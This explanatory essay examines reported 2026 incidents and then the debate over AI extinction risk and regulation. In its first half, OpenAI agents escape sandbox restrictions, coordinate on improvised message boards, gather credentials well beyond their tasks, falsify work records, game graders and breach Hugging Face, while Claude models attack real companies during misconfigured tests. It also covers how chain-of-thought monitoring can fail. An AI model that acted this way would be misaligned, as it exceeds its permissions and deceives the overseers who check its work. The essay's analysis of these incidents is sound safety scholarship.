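The first warning came from an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not open. OpenAI had cut off the agent's internet access without realising that this made the task impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around the restriction. It did not find one, but agents in later training runs did.

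By late July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. In its report, OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic started looking for similar cases only after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from test environments run with an outside partner, then gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

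The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player attacks a practice system to retrieve hidden text. The exercises were meant to run in isolated, fictional networks, but someone had set up the environment wrongly. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the earliest incident happened in April. On 23 July, Anthropic began its review and suspended all its tests of hacking ability. It had found all three incidents by the next day and told the organisations on 27 July.

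State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that the models got into the organisations' production systems and that two of the three organisations had not noticed.

These incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment than the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents wrote that they were breaking the rules, whereas Anthropic's models were doing roughly what Anthropic had asked, but to the wrong target. The incidents are most informative about how models react to signs that a target is real. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved (Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model) each reacted differently. A developer therefore can't assume that if one model stops in such a situation, its successor will too.

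The breaches were also rare. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found breaches in six, or about one in 23,500. That rate depends on how often the test environment was faulty as well as on how the models behaved, so it can't be used to predict what would happen elsewhere. Rarity is only partly reassuring, because a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will encounter events that a person testing a model by hand would be unlikely to see.

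### How common such behaviour is

Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after Anthropic's announcement that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. The Financial Express reports that Meta then disclosed a similar breach on 5 August and Google confirmed three cases affecting corporate systems on 18 September. Wijk and colleagues mention improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents too. According to The Decoder, METR had also documented dozens of less serious incidents across all the major AI companies.

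The behaviour is evidently not limited to one company or model. Its frequency is harder to estimate, because companies found many of these cases by searching old records after someone else's announcement. A sudden run of disclosures could mean that agents had become more likely to break rules, or that people had started looking. Both are probably true, since agents also became much more capable over the same period, and less capable ones could not have broken in.

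### The case that these were security failures

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay 15 months before these incidents, but its argument suggests that they were ordinary security failures. OpenAI let thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated share a service that gave them more access than they needed. Staff saw an alarm and let the test continue. Anthropic's environment was misconfigured. A security team would have recognised all of these mistakes before language models existed.

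OpenAI's remedies are also familiar, and close to the safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor list. The company has narrowed its agents' access, added independent layers of isolation, extended its monitoring and started building tools to shut down tests quickly. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also regards AI's failures as an engineering problem that companies can manage safely, according to the Financial Express, though he has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

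OpenAI also tested what its ordinary safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that its customers' agents use reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. If these results hold up, the July agents' behavior is weak evidence of how the products people use would behave.

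A hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that would attack an outside system may still not be enough for a company that runs very many agents. If one in 100 would attack, 200 out of 20,000 would do so, and the reduction would still leave two. In July, a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others were posting on it within hours.

On this reading, the agents' intentions were also mild. They were trying to get a passing score, as OpenAI had asked, and had no plans beyond the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

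### The case that the agents were pursuing something new

In its summary of the incident, OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This matches Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of misalignment, because the agents acted against their developer's intent. Under the new-threat reading, OpenAI had also trained the agents to behave this way without meaning to or noticing.

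OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received a reward. Agents also learned to probe the systems around them when their usual tools did not work, which also earned rewards and became more frequent. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. This is an example of the first premise of the misalignment argument, because OpenAI rewarded results and got agents that pursued them in ways it did not want.

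The agents' cooperation is harder to explain as just breaking rules to get a better score. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others cheat. Agents that organised the work sought out those with little time left and pressed them to take part. Nobody had instructed the agents to do any of this. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to having trained its models to work together using an official tool, a habit it says they carried over to situations where the tool was absent. If so, training for something else had given the agents something like a goal of their own, which was to help other agents.

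The evidence for the second premise is mixed. As the argument predicts, the agents gathered passwords, computing space and administrator accounts well beyond what their tasks called for. But they did much less to stay switched on. Several crashed their own runs to benefit the group, and when Hugging Face cut off their access, some noted this and waited. Agents that sacrifice themselves for a shared project are no safer than agents that don't, but they differ from the self-preserving machine the argument usually describes.

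Some agents also tried to hide what they were doing. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their work, and about 7% falsified parts of theirs. Every falsification the investigators found was a small experiment. The agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. This falls well short of deceptive alignment, in which a system conceals its goals from its developers over a long period, but the same techniques for falsifying records would also deceive people who read them.

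### What became of the low-stakes filter

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that unreliable systems fail in unimportant uses first, and these incidents happened in that order. An agent tried to break out of its restrictions over a spreadsheet in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Narayanan and Kapoor's further expectation, that such behaviour would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign", held up less well. OpenAI kept training the model and rewarding similar behaviour, and it closed one route to the internet without finding out why its agents kept looking for one. A robot that steals paperclips gets caught because the shopkeeper complains, but an agent that misbehaves in one of the millions of attempts in a training run may go unnoticed and may even get a higher score.

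Their expectation that such agents would be more ineffective than dangerous also needs revising, because the agents Wijk and colleagues studied were both. The agents broke into a company even though, as far as the researchers could establish, they never found a general way to fool the scorer, and the scorer they expected did not exist.

Neither reading has the independent evidence it needs most. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The account of how training went wrong comes from OpenAI alone, though it is fairly credible because it reflects badly on the company. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the researchers' report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. To analyse more than a thousand very long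 records, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder reports that METR now wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers study what drove the worst of them.

### Whether the danger begins with deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI's benefits and risks "as arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They therefore conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly influence AI's effects, because the methods must first be deployed, which happens slowly.

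None of the agents in these breaches was working for a customer, and nobody had decided that they were reliable enough for important work. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant to become a product, and its unauthorised behaviour began in training. Anthropic's breaches happened during tests, and one involved an unreleased model. Narayanan and Kapoor's filter governs the access that organisations grant, so it doesn't cover access that agents take without permission. A developer also can't wait for proof that a model is reliable before testing its ability to do harm, because the test is part of that proof. The developer may have to switch off some safeguards to get an accurate result.

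They could reply that "primarily" leaves room for exceptions, and that the damage was small compared with what criminals do with finished products. Their essay does mention that an agent might escape and copy itself, and treats this as a form of misalignment. A better reply would be that an agent is deployed as soon as it can act on real systems, whether or not anyone has paid for it. By that standard, OpenAI had deployed its agents when it connected them to a service with a path to the internet.

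This distinction is sensible, but it makes the original claim much less reassuring. Hospitals and banks take years to adopt a new model, while the laboratory that made it can run tens of thousands of copies within days. If those copies can do harm outside the laboratory, the speed of progress matters directly, because each new model runs at this scale before any customer has had time to be cautious.

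### Models that recognise tests

Researchers have known since at least 2025 that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and some models write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. In experiments, models that took a situation for a test tended to misbehave less. This makes the third premise more plausible, but a model can recognize a test without having a hidden goal, because test questions are often tidy and artificial and models learn from text that includes many descriptions of such tests.

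In the 2026 incidents, models misjudged their situation in two ways. OpenAI's agents knew they were being tested, but spent days on what they wrongly thought the scorer would check. Anthropic's models mistook real systems for imaginary ones. A model that has learned that strange situations are usually tests may behave worse in a real one, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Discussions of test recognition usually concern the opposite problem, in which models behave better because they recognise a test.

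Making tests more realistic should help with models that behave well only when they recognise a test. It could also make models more likely to mistake a real system for a test, since a model trained on very realistic tests has less reason to believe that anything is real. Developers could address this by teaching models to treat every system as if it might be real, which would have helped in Anthropic's case. But this would make it harder to measure how well a model can attack, as Anthropic was trying to do.

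### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is the main evidence of why the July agents acted as they did, and phrases such as "the agents expected" refer to what they wrote there. The agents were open in it, even about their attempts to deceive the scorer. OpenAI says if its present system for monitoring this reasoning had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

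This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that developers have an advantage over deceptive models, because developers can read a model's reasoning as it plans, which they could not do with a human intruder. But the advantage lasts only as long as the reasoning faithfully describes what the model is doing, and there are several reasons to doubt that it will continue to do so.

Models sometimes leave out of their written reasoning what influenced their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. The same year, researchers at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it could learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this might explain why the agents did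 so little to disguise their reasoning while working hard to disguise their actions. If so, the agents' reasoning may stay this open only as long as developers resist training models on it.

Reasoning can also become hard to read even when nothing is being hidden. Wijk and colleagues could not understand some passages, and they needed a great deal of context to make sense of much of the rest. Agents sent each other dense strings of abbreviations, which other agents seemed to understand immediately. People can't read millions of pages of this, so companies have other AI models do it. In the investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it did not make clear that one plainly deceptive act was deceptive.

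An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. In June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were using an improvised message board, and they let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the July agents, whose plans staff could read, but it would do much less against agents that had learned not to write their plans down.

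## Probability estimates and expert warnings

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did limited damage, and nobody can test how likely AI is to cause human extinction. People weighing that possibility against AI's benefits have to rely on estimates, which come mostly from surveys, forecasting tournaments and individual experts.

### Why the estimate decides the policy

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so a 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 8 million lives, and a 10% chance means 800 million. By this reasoning, even a 0.1% chance is a serious problem.

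The estimate also determines which policies would do more good than harm. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but would delay new medicines and so cause 5 million deaths. In expectation, the policy would save 80 million lives if the risk is 10%, but only 800,000 if the risk is 0.1%. It would save more lives than it loses only if the risk is above about 0.6%.

That figure counts only people now alive. Counting another 800 billion people who might live later lowers the balance point to about 0.006%, and nearly any estimate of the risk then justifies the policy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad for this reason, and that calculations with infinities tend to give absurd results. They also doubt that anyone knows whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. If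 limiting access to AI made a catastrophe more likely, as they think it might, a higher estimate of the risk would be a reason not to limit access.

### Whether anything supports the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object that the probabilities have no foundation. They describe two ways to justify a probability. A car insurer can count how often similar drivers have crashed. A poker player can calculate from an exact model of the deck. If she holds four hearts and nine of the 47 cards she can't see are hearts, the next card has a 19% chance of being a heart. AI catastrophe has no class of similar past events and no precise model, so an estimate is a forecaster's personal judgement, and these judgements often differ by orders of magnitude.

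This fairly describes where the numbers come from, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because a lack of grounds for an estimate of 10% would also undermine an estimate of 0.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because they think research could settle whether the true risk is zero, as further measurements did for asteroid YR4. They don't think research could do the same for nuclear war.

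In the AI Futures Project's reply, Scott Alexander says that the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters of nuclear war disagree too. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16% and a quarter put it above 40%. In another exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. The historical base rate is one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but no sensible forecaster would stick to it if Vladimir Putin announced an attack on live television. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI will behave like an agent, could settle either question. Alexander grants that the AI question is harder, but he considers the difference one of degree.

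Alexander also argues that the distinction would be dangerous even if it were coherent. In early March 2020, some commentators extrapolated from the spread of the coronavirus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others thought this forecast required too many unproven assumptions, and that the world usually changes slowly. Alexander thinks people should have acted on their best guess at the time, because certainty might come too late. He anticipates the objection that he picked a scare that came true rather than one that didn't, such as the 1910 panic about Halley's Comet. He replies that he is only asking people not to treat great uncertainty as proof of safety.

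Alexander is right that we shouldn't treat a risk as zero just because it might be zero. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the overall risk is 5%, or 400 million expected deaths. But he is less fair to Narayanan and Kapoor when he reads them as telling officials to ignore such risks. He admits that this is his interpretation, and in their essay they make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal.

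The distinction helps people decide when to act. In the same example, if research could establish the truth in time, people would need expensive precautions in only one case out of ten. With the asteroid, astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and could expect an answer years before it. Nobody knows when AI might become dangerous or how long the research will take. Waiting for an answer is therefore much riskier with AI, and how much riskier depends on how fast AI will improve, which is disputed.

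The coronavirus comparison also has a weakness. In March 2020 the virus was already killing people, and forecasters were worried about the curve of infections. The curves for AI measure ability, and predicting deaths from them requires further argument.

### What the surveys asked and found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had all published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About two-thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extinction or something comparable at least a 5% chance.

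The researchers' answers varied with the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked how likely future AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked other respondents about that outcome as a result of people being unable to control AI, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Many of the researchers evidently had no settled figure, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the foundations of such estimates.

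In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters, put more effort into each forecast. They spent months making forecasts, explaining them and trying to change one another's minds. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. The policy that would cause 5 million deaths would save about 3 million lives by the superforecasters' estimate and 24 million by the experts', so the two groups should disagree about whether to adopt it.

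The tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups, especially the superforecasters, expected slower progress than occurred, which weakens any case for a low risk that rests on AI improving slowly. This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, because someone can expect fast progress and also expect people to keep control. The institute found no clear link between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts and their estimates of existential risk.

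### Whether discussion narrowed the gap

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and questioning experts.

| Group | Asked in | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
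| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Sceptical group, after discussion | 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, after discussion | 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, general wording | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| AI researchers, loss-of-control wording | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 10% |

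The worried group had started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%, so discussion hardly narrowed the gap. The gap does not seem to have come from misunderstanding, since each side learned to describe the other's arguments well. They also mostly agreed about the next few years. Their best short-term test was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The July 2026 agents gathered resources but did little to avoid shutdown, so even those incidents would not settle this test.

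The two groups disagreed mostly about the burden of proof. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction is extremely rare, and they wanted strong evidence before predicting anything different. The worried group thought that building something more capable than humans should be considered dangerous until someone shows it is safe. Much of their dispute about this century is about timing, because their estimates for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome for humanity within the next thousand years at about 30%, and the worried group put it at about 40%.

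Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement differently, using language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. For each pair of opposed conclusions, the models identified the claims on which the two arguments conflicted. They then identified the root conflicts, which are those that would remain even if another conflict were settled.

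On existential risk, 40% of the root conflicts were about causes and effects, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and only 11% about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy replies that people would get no second chance after an existential accident.

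These percentages come from a single podcast, whose guests are not a sample of experts. They also depend on how the language models sorted the arguments. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196, but their check did not cover the later sorting of conflicts. Still, Koçak and colleagues point out that the earlier adversarial collaboration also traced the dispute to forecasts and beliefs about causes, even though its participants had months in which hidden moral differences could have surfaced.

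In principle, evidence can resolve a disagreement about forecasts more easily than one about moral convictions. But these forecasts concern AI systems that don't exist yet, so two people may agree that evidence should settle their disagreement and still find almost none that could do so before 2030.

### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts about resigning reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. He said executives express this fear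 in private but sound calmer in the press.

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the reply from Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests the company's alignment work. He agreed about the belief and put his estimate at more than 10% within the next decade. He considers the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, and he says Anthropic has no plan to solve alignment for such systems. Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called the estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight the next day.

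Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of 2030 being the end of the world. His forecast covers a shorter period than Hubinger's, though headlines presented it as a rebuttal. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be about 4%, or less if the danger depends on a superintelligence that takes years to build. The two still disagree, since Huang puts the risk at zero. Hong (2026) reports in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* that Huang argues the warnings lack a scientific basis and that safety is mainly a matter of engineering. That may be a reason to expect a low risk, but a forecast of exactly 0% requires a certainty that no existing model could provide. Huang does not dismiss the subject altogether, and NDTV Profit's *AI Doomsday By 2030?* (2026) notes that he disagreed with President Trump's description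 of fears about AI as a "hoax".

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave no probability. In a July interview, Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg says U.S. should accelerate AI development, not restrict it*, he said optimism "should empirically be the default assumption", citing historical parallels, recent jobs data and his own use of AI. In September, he said it was up to each company to make its technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). His evidence has little bearing on extinction. Both the normal-technology camp and the *AI 2027* camp expect ordinary jobs figures until strong AGI arrives, so the figures would look much the same whether or not Hubinger is right.

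Coxon's testimony, with which two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, is good evidence of what people in the laboratories believe but weaker evidence that they are right. Anthropic has presented itself since its founding as the company that takes AI's dangers seriously, so it probably attracts people who were already worried. Coxon, Hubinger and Hinton also know the same arguments, so their views are not independent evidence. Hubinger did not publish a calculation that others could check.

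News reports then made the number look more exact than it was. Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, gives it as "a 10 percent chance", although "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. He argues that a 10% chance of extinction is a reason to stop and think, even though people would leave the umbrella at home for a 10% chance of rain, because so much more is at stake.

### Whether the warnings serve the industry

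Some critics think the warnings are good for business. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies direct attention to harms that have not happened, and that this works better than the cigarette companies' tactic in the 1950s of answering evidence of harm by asking for more research. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were worried about discrimination and deepfakes, Elon Musk and others called for a pause in the development of new language models. None of the executives who signed then paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning of extinction and praised its voluntary rules. Some months later, she pushed to weaken the act.

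The technology critic Paris Marx advises readers not to trust the industry's account of where its technology is heading. The linguist Emily Bender objects to how the news media decide who counts as an expert. She told Prospect magazine that society needs many kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies. The magazine complains that the press believes people in the industry too readily and labels its critics "sceptics". An engineer may know better than anyone how a model behaves in training, but knowing how governments, markets and armies will respond to it requires different expertise.

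Kayser-Bril's chronology suggests, but doesn't prove, that the warnings caused the later retreat on regulation. He himself doubts that the executives agreed on a plan, and thinks they more likely saw that the story worked and went along with it. The theory also explains some people's behaviour much better than others'. A chief executive might gain from making a product sound all-powerful. But Coxon gave up his job, denied that his warning was a marketing stunt, and said a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities might be necessary, while both companies he criticised were preparing to sell shares to the public. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the industry's central project. The warnings also began before the products existed, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT.

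Some critics also say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, fears that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will neglect the technology in front of them. The AI Futures Project replied to a similar complaint in 2025. By its count, papers at the major AI conferences on matters such as bias and fairness outnumbered those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one, and no law aimed at catastrophic misalignment had yet passed. By that measure, talk of extinction had not crowded out other research, though the project is a party to the dispute and a count of papers doesn't measure the attention of ministers or journalists.

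Commercial interest also gives companies reasons to play down the danger. Nvidia sells the chips the industry runs on, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. BOL News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang pushes back on AI doomsday claims* quotes Huang's answer that Nvidia's success depends on people using AI safely. That gives the company a reason to prevent failures that customers would blame on its products, but much less reason to support limits on how many chips they buy. Mint points out that Meta trails OpenAI and Anthropic, so a general limit on development speed could preserve its rivals' lead. Huang, in turn, suspects that the companies issuing warnings want relief from existing laws.

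A financial motive is a reason to give a company's claims about AI risk less weight, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta all have one. It doesn't show whether the claims are true, because cigarette companies would have had the same motive to call smoking harmless even if it had been. People also disagree when the companies are left out. The superforecasters had no chips or models to sell, yet they gave much lower risk estimates than most of the academics and engineers who answered the AI Impacts survey.

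## Ordinary regulation or exceptional restrictions

Governments have to choose AI policies while informed people's estimates of the risk still differ by more than a factor of 100. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to harm. Many people who see AI as a new kind of threat prefer nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and some want to ban superintelligence.

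The preference for ordinary regulatory tools predates ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) reports that Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two colleagues asked the US standards agency to presume that AI's risks are extensions of those posed by other technologies "unless proven otherwise". Governments still face the hard question of what to do while neither view can be proven.

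### Resilience

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list policies they think would be useful no matter what AI turns out to be. Some strengthen society in general, for example by protecting the free press. Some give governments the means to act later, such as technical staff, research money and transparency rules for developers. Others prepare for particular harms through early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

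They also favour competition, open-weight models and several regulators instead of one. They admit that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change policy.

Resilience divides the work of defence among many institutions. A legislature pays for security testing, an agency passes on warnings, a company that makes synthetic DNA checks its orders, and a hospital installs its updates. Suppose an attack has to get past four defences, and each independently stops half of the attacks that reach it. About 6% of attacks succeed. If one defence collapses, the share doubles to 12.5%, but the other three still stop most attacks. In practice the defences may not be independent, because a convincing email written by an AI can fool both a filter and an employee.

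Resilience usually fails because too few people do their part. In their 2026 reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call governments' record on resilience underwhelming. In the United States, Congress would have to pass and fund laws and agencies would have to cooperate, but decades of added procedures and veto points have made both difficult. The federal government had taken no concrete action even on audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. Resilience also can't help a society that has suffered an unrecoverable accident, so it is an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares only if smaller failures come first.

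### Nonproliferation

Nonproliferation depends on a few gatekeepers. A government can restrict exports of advanced chips, require a licence to build or distribute powerful models, or forbid open-weight releases, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. Narayanan and Kapoor also count some technical measures as nonproliferation, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or preventing customers from retraining it, because these keep control with the developer.

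Having fewer companies with dangerous models reduces the risk of a leak, but one leak can undo the whole policy. If each company has a 5% chance a year of losing its model's parameters to a thief or a careless employee, the chance of at least one leak in the first year is 64% with 20 companies and 23% with five. Over three years, the chance with five companies rises to 54%.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments relying on such a policy will neglect the defences they need after a leak. Criminals can ignore licensing rules, and as training gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh measures to enforce them. Restrictions also concentrate expertise. If only a few companies can build frontier models, only their employees have the access that some safety research requires.

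### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In his May 2026 essay, Thompson wrote that new technologies normally go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulators impose order, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining. But he concluded that AI is abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor quote him as writing that this "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that keep dangerous products off the market.

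Thompson did not specify which regulations he wanted, so Narayanan and Kapoor define "extraordinary intervention" themselves in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply. Such an intervention tends to be precautionary, restricting people because of expected harm, not demonstrated harm. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. It also bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. Narayanan and Kapoor regard these features as matters of degree, and think an intervention with more of them needs a stronger justification, especially if a less restrictive remedy exists.

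Precaution alone does not make a regulation exceptional. Congress passed the law that requires drug companies to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. A law requiring licences for AI models would also be precautionary, and it would burden developers because of what criminals might do, but it would not bypass Congress.

The definition also suits misuse better than loss of control. A developer is not directly responsible when a criminal uses its model to rob a bank, but OpenAI was responsible when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the harm had already happened. By Narayanan and Kapoor's test, a law requiring laboratories to isolate their agents properly would hardly be extraordinary.

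In June 2026, the US government took a step that had all three features. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department, citing national security risks, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension lasted several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

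The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay made anyone safer. Thompson could reply that officials had no suitable law to use. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think governments are drawn to such orders because ordinary lawmaking works so badly, but they would rather repair lawmaking.

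### Nuclear weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor use nuclear weapons to show how much effort exceptional control takes. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. They argue that it could be enforced only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent for AI, because the main techniques are widely known and rival states can match the best models within months.

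Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, thinks advanced chips are the equivalent. Miotti (2026) explains in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and mostly Nvidia's designs. Data centres that use these chips need as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

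Chips do limit who can train a new frontier model. They limit who can use an existing model much less, because people can copy it and run it on far fewer chips, whereas nobody can copy uranium. The nuclear comparison is therefore a better argument for stopping the first superintelligence than for keeping existing hacking abilities away from criminals.

Miotti also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have such weapons by 1975, and today nine do, so the controls probably slowed their spread. Nuclear policy has partly succeeded even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have the weapons outside the treaty. A ban on superintelligence with four such exceptions would fail completely if one superintelligence could overpower every government, as Miotti believes.

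### Encryption and dynamite

In the 1990s, the US government feared that encryption would let criminals communicate in secret. It restricted exports of encryption software, proposed building in a way for officials to read encrypted messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later removed most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a warning against restricting a technology before its benefits are clear.

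The precedent is weaker for AI that can break into networks. Encryption mainly protects its users, while a hacking model can help attackers as directly as it helps defenders. The T-shirts are more relevant, since they show how hard it is to restrict something after people have published it. That difficulty applies to open-weight models but not to a model that a company keeps on its own servers.

Congress handled another scare better. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that at first would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Ordinary lawmaking narrowed the restriction, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would want.

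Dynamite is their example of a technology that did lead people to accept more government power. After terrorists began using it, the FBI expanded its surveillance. The case also shows that people can lose some liberty even when a product stays on sale, because the state may watch them more closely instead of banning the product. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that orders for synthetic DNA be screened, which is a much milder version of the same tradeoff.

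### How much time a restriction buys

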